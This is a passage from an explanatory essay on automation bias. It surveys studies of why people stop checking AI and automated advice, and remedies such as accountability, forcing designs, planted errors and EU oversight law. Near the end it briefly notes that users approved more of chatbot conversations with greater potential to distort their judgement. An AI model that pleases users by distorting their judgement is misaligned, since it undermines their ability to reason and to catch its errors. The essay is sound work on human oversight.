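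Commercial interests make both employees' productivity estimates and their warnings harder to interpret. Employees of an AI company benefit if customers believe that its model quadruples a researcher's output, so their estimates deserve some discount. An earlier letter by laboratory staff, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. Those incentives would discourage speaking out, so the 2026 letter is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Still, asking for tools to slow everyone down harms a company less than slowing down alone, and warnings about a product's power can also advertise it. OpenAI publicly supported the 2026 letter's aim, which made signing safer for its staff, though 267 people across the companies signed anonymously.

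People also choose whether to take these jobs and whether to stay in them. Some join a laboratory because they are enthusiastic about AI and others because they fear it and hope to make it safer, so they may have held the same views before they used the company's models. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had signed the letter, resigned in September and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Each departure like his makes the remaining staff slightly more confident on average, even if nobody has changed their mind. A laboratory could measure the effect of daily contact by surveying employees when they arrive and again a year later, including those who have quit.

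## What brings checking back

People who understand how a system works can still stop checking it, so explaining the risk to them is unlikely to be enough. Researchers have tried other remedies, nearly all in single sessions with volunteers. The cost rule, p × d × L > c, shows what a remedy could change. An employer can make the person who checks bear more of the loss (L), give her a more accurate idea of the error rate (p), or redesign the work so that a check catches more errors (d) or takes less time or effort (c).

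### Answering for the result

If the administrator's manager may ask her to justify her replies, she bears part of the loss from a wrong one, so a two-minute check seems more worthwhile.

The evidence that accountability makes people check more is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that people held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that similar accountability made no significant difference to professional pilots, perhaps because pilots already answer for their passengers every working day. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996), which also tested students, found that people who felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors.

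*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a simulated combat task in which 52 students identified targets with a decision aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless they were held accountable. The groups were small, so this is only weak evidence that accountability helps most when the aid makes many errors.

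Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and doubt that accountability works at all. They rely mainly on a study by Kupfer and colleagues, in which 93 people chose job candidates with the help of an AI dashboard. Warning people that the AI could err made them check significantly more, but stressing their responsibility did not. However, Romeo and Conti searched only for studies published since 2015, so they missed the favourable result from 2000. Shaw and Nave's participants also rejected more wrong answers when they received pay and feedback, which suggests that personal stakes can matter.

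Accountability can also backfire. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who answer to someone may try to guess what that person wants, and make worse decisions as a result. If the manager chose the chatbot and likes it, the administrator may feel safer repeating its answer than contradicting it. If she has no time to check, making her responsible gives the office someone to blame but doesn't lead to more checking.

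### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In Bahner, Hüper and Manzey's life-support simulation, people who had seen the aid fail during training checked more of what they needed to. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found a narrower effect in a later experiment, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They trained 24 people on a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. For some, the system failed to raise some alarms during training, while others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms later monitored the alarms more closely and overlooked fewer faults. But they were no more careful about the aid's diagnoses, and they followed wrong ones about as often as the others.

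The study had 24 participants, so it could have missed a modest improvement. Still, the result makes sense, because the trainees had learned that alarms can fail but had not experienced a wrong diagnosis. Training would have to include every important kind of failure, and a chatbot can fail in new ways after each update. The abstract of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* says that training can't prevent automation bias, which fits the results for wrong diagnoses but is too strong for missed alarms.

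The order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses also matters. Romeo and Conti describe an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors. Those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated the system. A course that shows only failures might therefore teach people to reject good advice.

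None of these studies included a follow-up months later to see whether the lesson had lasted. Under the invented trust rule from earlier, ten good replies undo the effect of one failure, and the administrator gets that many in half a day.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Another approach makes people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three designs with 199 online participants. In one, people gave their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the AI's. In another, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's answer, and in the third they had to click to see it. Buçinca and colleagues call these designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements.

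Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then replace it with something similar in flavour but low in carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave its reasons, but in a quarter of the meals it failed to recognise the most important ingredient. The table shows how people did on that first choice.

| | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with a forcing design |
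|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people still did much worse with a wrong AI than with none, and the designs brought no overall gain. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and 67% with a forcing design. This 5-point drop may be chance, but the AI was right for three times as many meals as it was wrong, so the drop cancels most of the 19-point gain when the AI was wrong. On these figures, if all errors are equally bad, a forcing design improves accuracy only when the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time.

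The three designs did not differ significantly, so we can't conclude from this study that answering first works better than a pause. People's dislike of the designs is also less clear than later accounts suggest. Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) could be due to chance. Romeo and Conti write that people found the designs more mentally demanding, but difficulty ratings were almost identical. The stronger evidence is a correlation in which participants who liked and trusted their system more did worse when it was wrong.

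People who enjoy effortful thinking gained most. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who got the whole task right rose from 2% to 11%. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. De Jong describes a later study in which people engaged with a forcing design when they felt able to work out the answer, and otherwise relied on the AI. Writing down a guess first might therefore help the administrator, who knows the rules, more than a new colleague who doesn't. But the administrator may find it tedious, and after a few weeks she might type any number just to reach the reply. De Jong expects this kind of habituation because people also learn to dismiss repeated warnings.

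Doctors face a similar trade-off. Cabitza and colleagues, whom Romeo and Conti cite, had 12 radiologists and 44 cardiologists judge cases either before or after seeing the AI's reading. Seeing the AI's reading first made diagnoses more accurate but also made doctors more likely to follow its wrong readings. Doctors who judged first sometimes held too firmly to their own view, or came to trust the AI too much after it agreed with them.

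### Why explanations often fail

An explanation should help people see where an AI has gone wrong if they read it closely each time. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people instead form a general view of whether the AI is competent. The mere presence of an explanation can then make the AI seem more competent.

Romeo and Conti found several experiments that fit this account. In one, coloured maps showed 92 radiologists which parts of a mammogram had led to the AI's suggestion. The maps improved accuracy when the suggestion was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, probably because the radiologists looked at the highlighted areas and neglected the rest. In a study of personnel selection, complex explanations added to people's mental workload. In a study of psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, very simple explanations were especially misleading. Offering explanations in several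 formats did not help.

People do not reliably report how explanations affect them. In a study that the National Intelligence University (2023) describes, participants said they relied more on advice that came with better explanations, but their decisions showed that they did not.

The main counterexample is a maze experiment with 731 people, in which Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. On this view, people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, much as in the cost rule. An explanation helps when it makes checking easier, which a paragraph of fluent reasons may not do.

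Romeo and Conti therefore favour designs that get users to verify for themselves. In the study of job candidates, people who examined the AI's recommendations more thoroughly made better decisions, though that may be partly because careful people decide better anyway. Participants looked less closely when the dashboard gave a single matching score instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, although their decisions were no worse. Cabitza and colleagues tried a more radical design with 16 orthopaedists. It shows similar past X-rays, including some that count against the doctor's first impression, instead of giving an answer.

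A verification design might open the administrator's rulebook at the paragraph behind each reply. Suppose this cuts her check from two minutes to 20 seconds, and a missed error still wastes an hour. If one reply in 100 is wrong and she catches eight errors in ten, each check saves an average of 29 seconds, more than the 20 it takes, so checking is worthwhile again. But the highlighted paragraph could mislead her as the coloured maps misled the radiologists. If she stops noticing exceptions on other pages and catches only half the errors, each check saves 18 seconds, less than it takes. Liao and Sundar's verification buttons likewise worked only for people who clicked them.

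### Planted errors

An employer can plant known mistakes in the work to estimate how many errors still get through, which none of these remedies measures. The share of planted mistakes that a reviewer finds is an estimate of d.

Suppose the administrator's manager plants 20 errors in a batch of 200 chatbot replies. A reviewer finds 12 of them, or 60%, along with 6 real errors. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer also found about 60% of the real ones, so there were about 6/0.6 = 10 real errors and the reviewer missed about 4.

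The estimate is rough. Finding 12 of 20 planted errors is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so the number of real errors could be anywhere from 7 to 17. Planting more errors narrows this range, but the estimate still assumes that real and planted errors are equally hard to find, and that assumption matters more.

| Share of real errors the reviewer finds | Estimated real errors | Missed |
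|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 or 8 | 1 or 2 |
| 60% | 10 | 4 |
| 30% | 20 | 14 |

The assumption fails if the planted errors are cruder than the real ones. A manager might change 25 days to 250, while the chatbot's real error is to quote last year's rule in fluent prose. The estimate is then too low, especially for errors that the reviewer can't recognise, because the reviewer never finds any of them. If the planted errors are subtler than the real ones, the estimate is too high. The assumption also fails if the reviewer knows about the test and looks harder that day. A manager can make the planted errors more realistic by copying mistakes that the chatbot made and colleagues later reported.

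The estimate also helps decide whether a second review is worthwhile. If a second reviewer also catches 60%, and misses different things from the first, they would find 2.4 of the remaining 4 errors. At two minutes a reply, 200 replies take 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the second review saves time only if each error would otherwise waste more than about 2 hours and 45 minutes.

Planting errors may also keep people alert. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught more failures when the routine's reliability kept changing, and a reviewer who regularly finds something has a reason to keep looking. Airport security agencies use this idea when they insert images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. None of the studies above tested whether it would keep someone checking a chatbot for months. The manager must record every planted error, because the 8 that the reviewer missed would do more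 damage than the 4 real ones if they reached colleagues. She should also tell the reviewer afterwards which errors were planted, or he will think the chatbot is worse than it is.

### How organisations set the level of reliance

An employer decides what happens by default, how long people have to check and what their training rewards. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both use radar to track aircraft and missiles and can launch a missile without a human command, but both also have modes that leave the launch to a person.

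The Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default, and critics said its training favoured drills over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of them with coalition aircraft, which killed three people. In some of these incidents the system was waiting for human approval, and an operator approved an attack on a wrongly identified target. Requiring approval did little to prevent these mistakes because operators had learned to act quickly and trust the system.

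The Navy relied more on people. Several sailors help identify each radar contact, even when the system could do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warns that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft may malfunction. This approach can also fail. In 1988, while fighting Iranian vessels, the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's AEGIS system had correctly shown a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending.

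These cases suggest that an organisation's rules shape how far people rely on similar machines, but they are not a controlled comparison. Patriot crews had to plan for ballistic missiles, which leave very little time to decide, and the manual that Kahn and colleagues quote appeared three years after the *Vincennes* disaster. A few accidents can't show which approach is safer, and both systems have long records of success.

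Kahn and colleagues' account of Tesla shows the limits of reminders. US regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of the company's driver-assistance system apparently played a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars for a software update that made alerts more prominent and suspended the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The update required no training, and drivers could easily ignore the written summary. By April 2024 regulators were investigating the update.

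### What European law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as software for ranking job applicants. Companies that supply such a system must design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also enable those people to stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much ("automation bias"). For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions.

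These duties were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has since moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

Romeo and Conti cite legal scholars who think the Act does not deal adequately with automation bias. The evidence on remedies partly supports them. Awareness is one of the weaker remedies. In Bahner's experiment, people who had only heard that failures might occur monitored alarms less closely than those who had experienced them. But the warning in Kupfer's study did increase checking. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. A supplier could show much more about whether oversight works by planting errors and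 reporting how many typical users find.

### The cost of rejecting good advice

Making people suspicious of everything can do more harm than the errors it prevents. In *Automation*, Skitka reports results for the 80 students who used a flight simulator with or without a computer aid. The aid failed on 12 of 100 events. Students with the aid handled 88.7 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for students without it. The aided students gained about 11 events where the aid worked and lost about 6 where it failed, so ignoring it would have left them worse off. If they had also read their instruments as well as the unaided group did when the aid failed, they would have handled about 95 correctly.

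Lowering their trust would probably not have achieved this. The students already underrated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, yet they still followed an average of 3.9 of its 6 wrong recommendations. They needed to look at the instruments when the aid told them to act, and general doubts about it did not make them look.

Whether friction is worthwhile also depends on how rare errors are. Suppose the administrator's chatbot is wrong once in 100 replies, and a 30-second wait makes her 16 percentage points less likely to follow a wrong one, as the forcing designs did for Buçinca's participants. Over 100 replies she waits 50 minutes and avoids 0.16 errors, which is more than five hours of waiting for each error avoided. That wait is worthwhile for questions about parental leave, where a mistake wastes ten hours, but not for questions about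 public holidays. A design could therefore ask users for their own answer first only on topics where mistakes waste a lot of time.

Even selective friction may be hard to sell. De Jong notes that companies buy AI to work faster and will feel pressure to switch if a rival tool gives the same help without the delay. Users may also push developers to remove friction. In Buçinca's study, people who liked their system more did worse when the system was wrong, and Claude's users approved of conversations more often when those conversations had more potential to distort their judgement. The administrator's employer pays for her mistakes and can compare error rates before and after a change, so it has some reason to accept slower answers. Someone choosing a chatbot at home notices the delays but rarely learns which errors they prevented.
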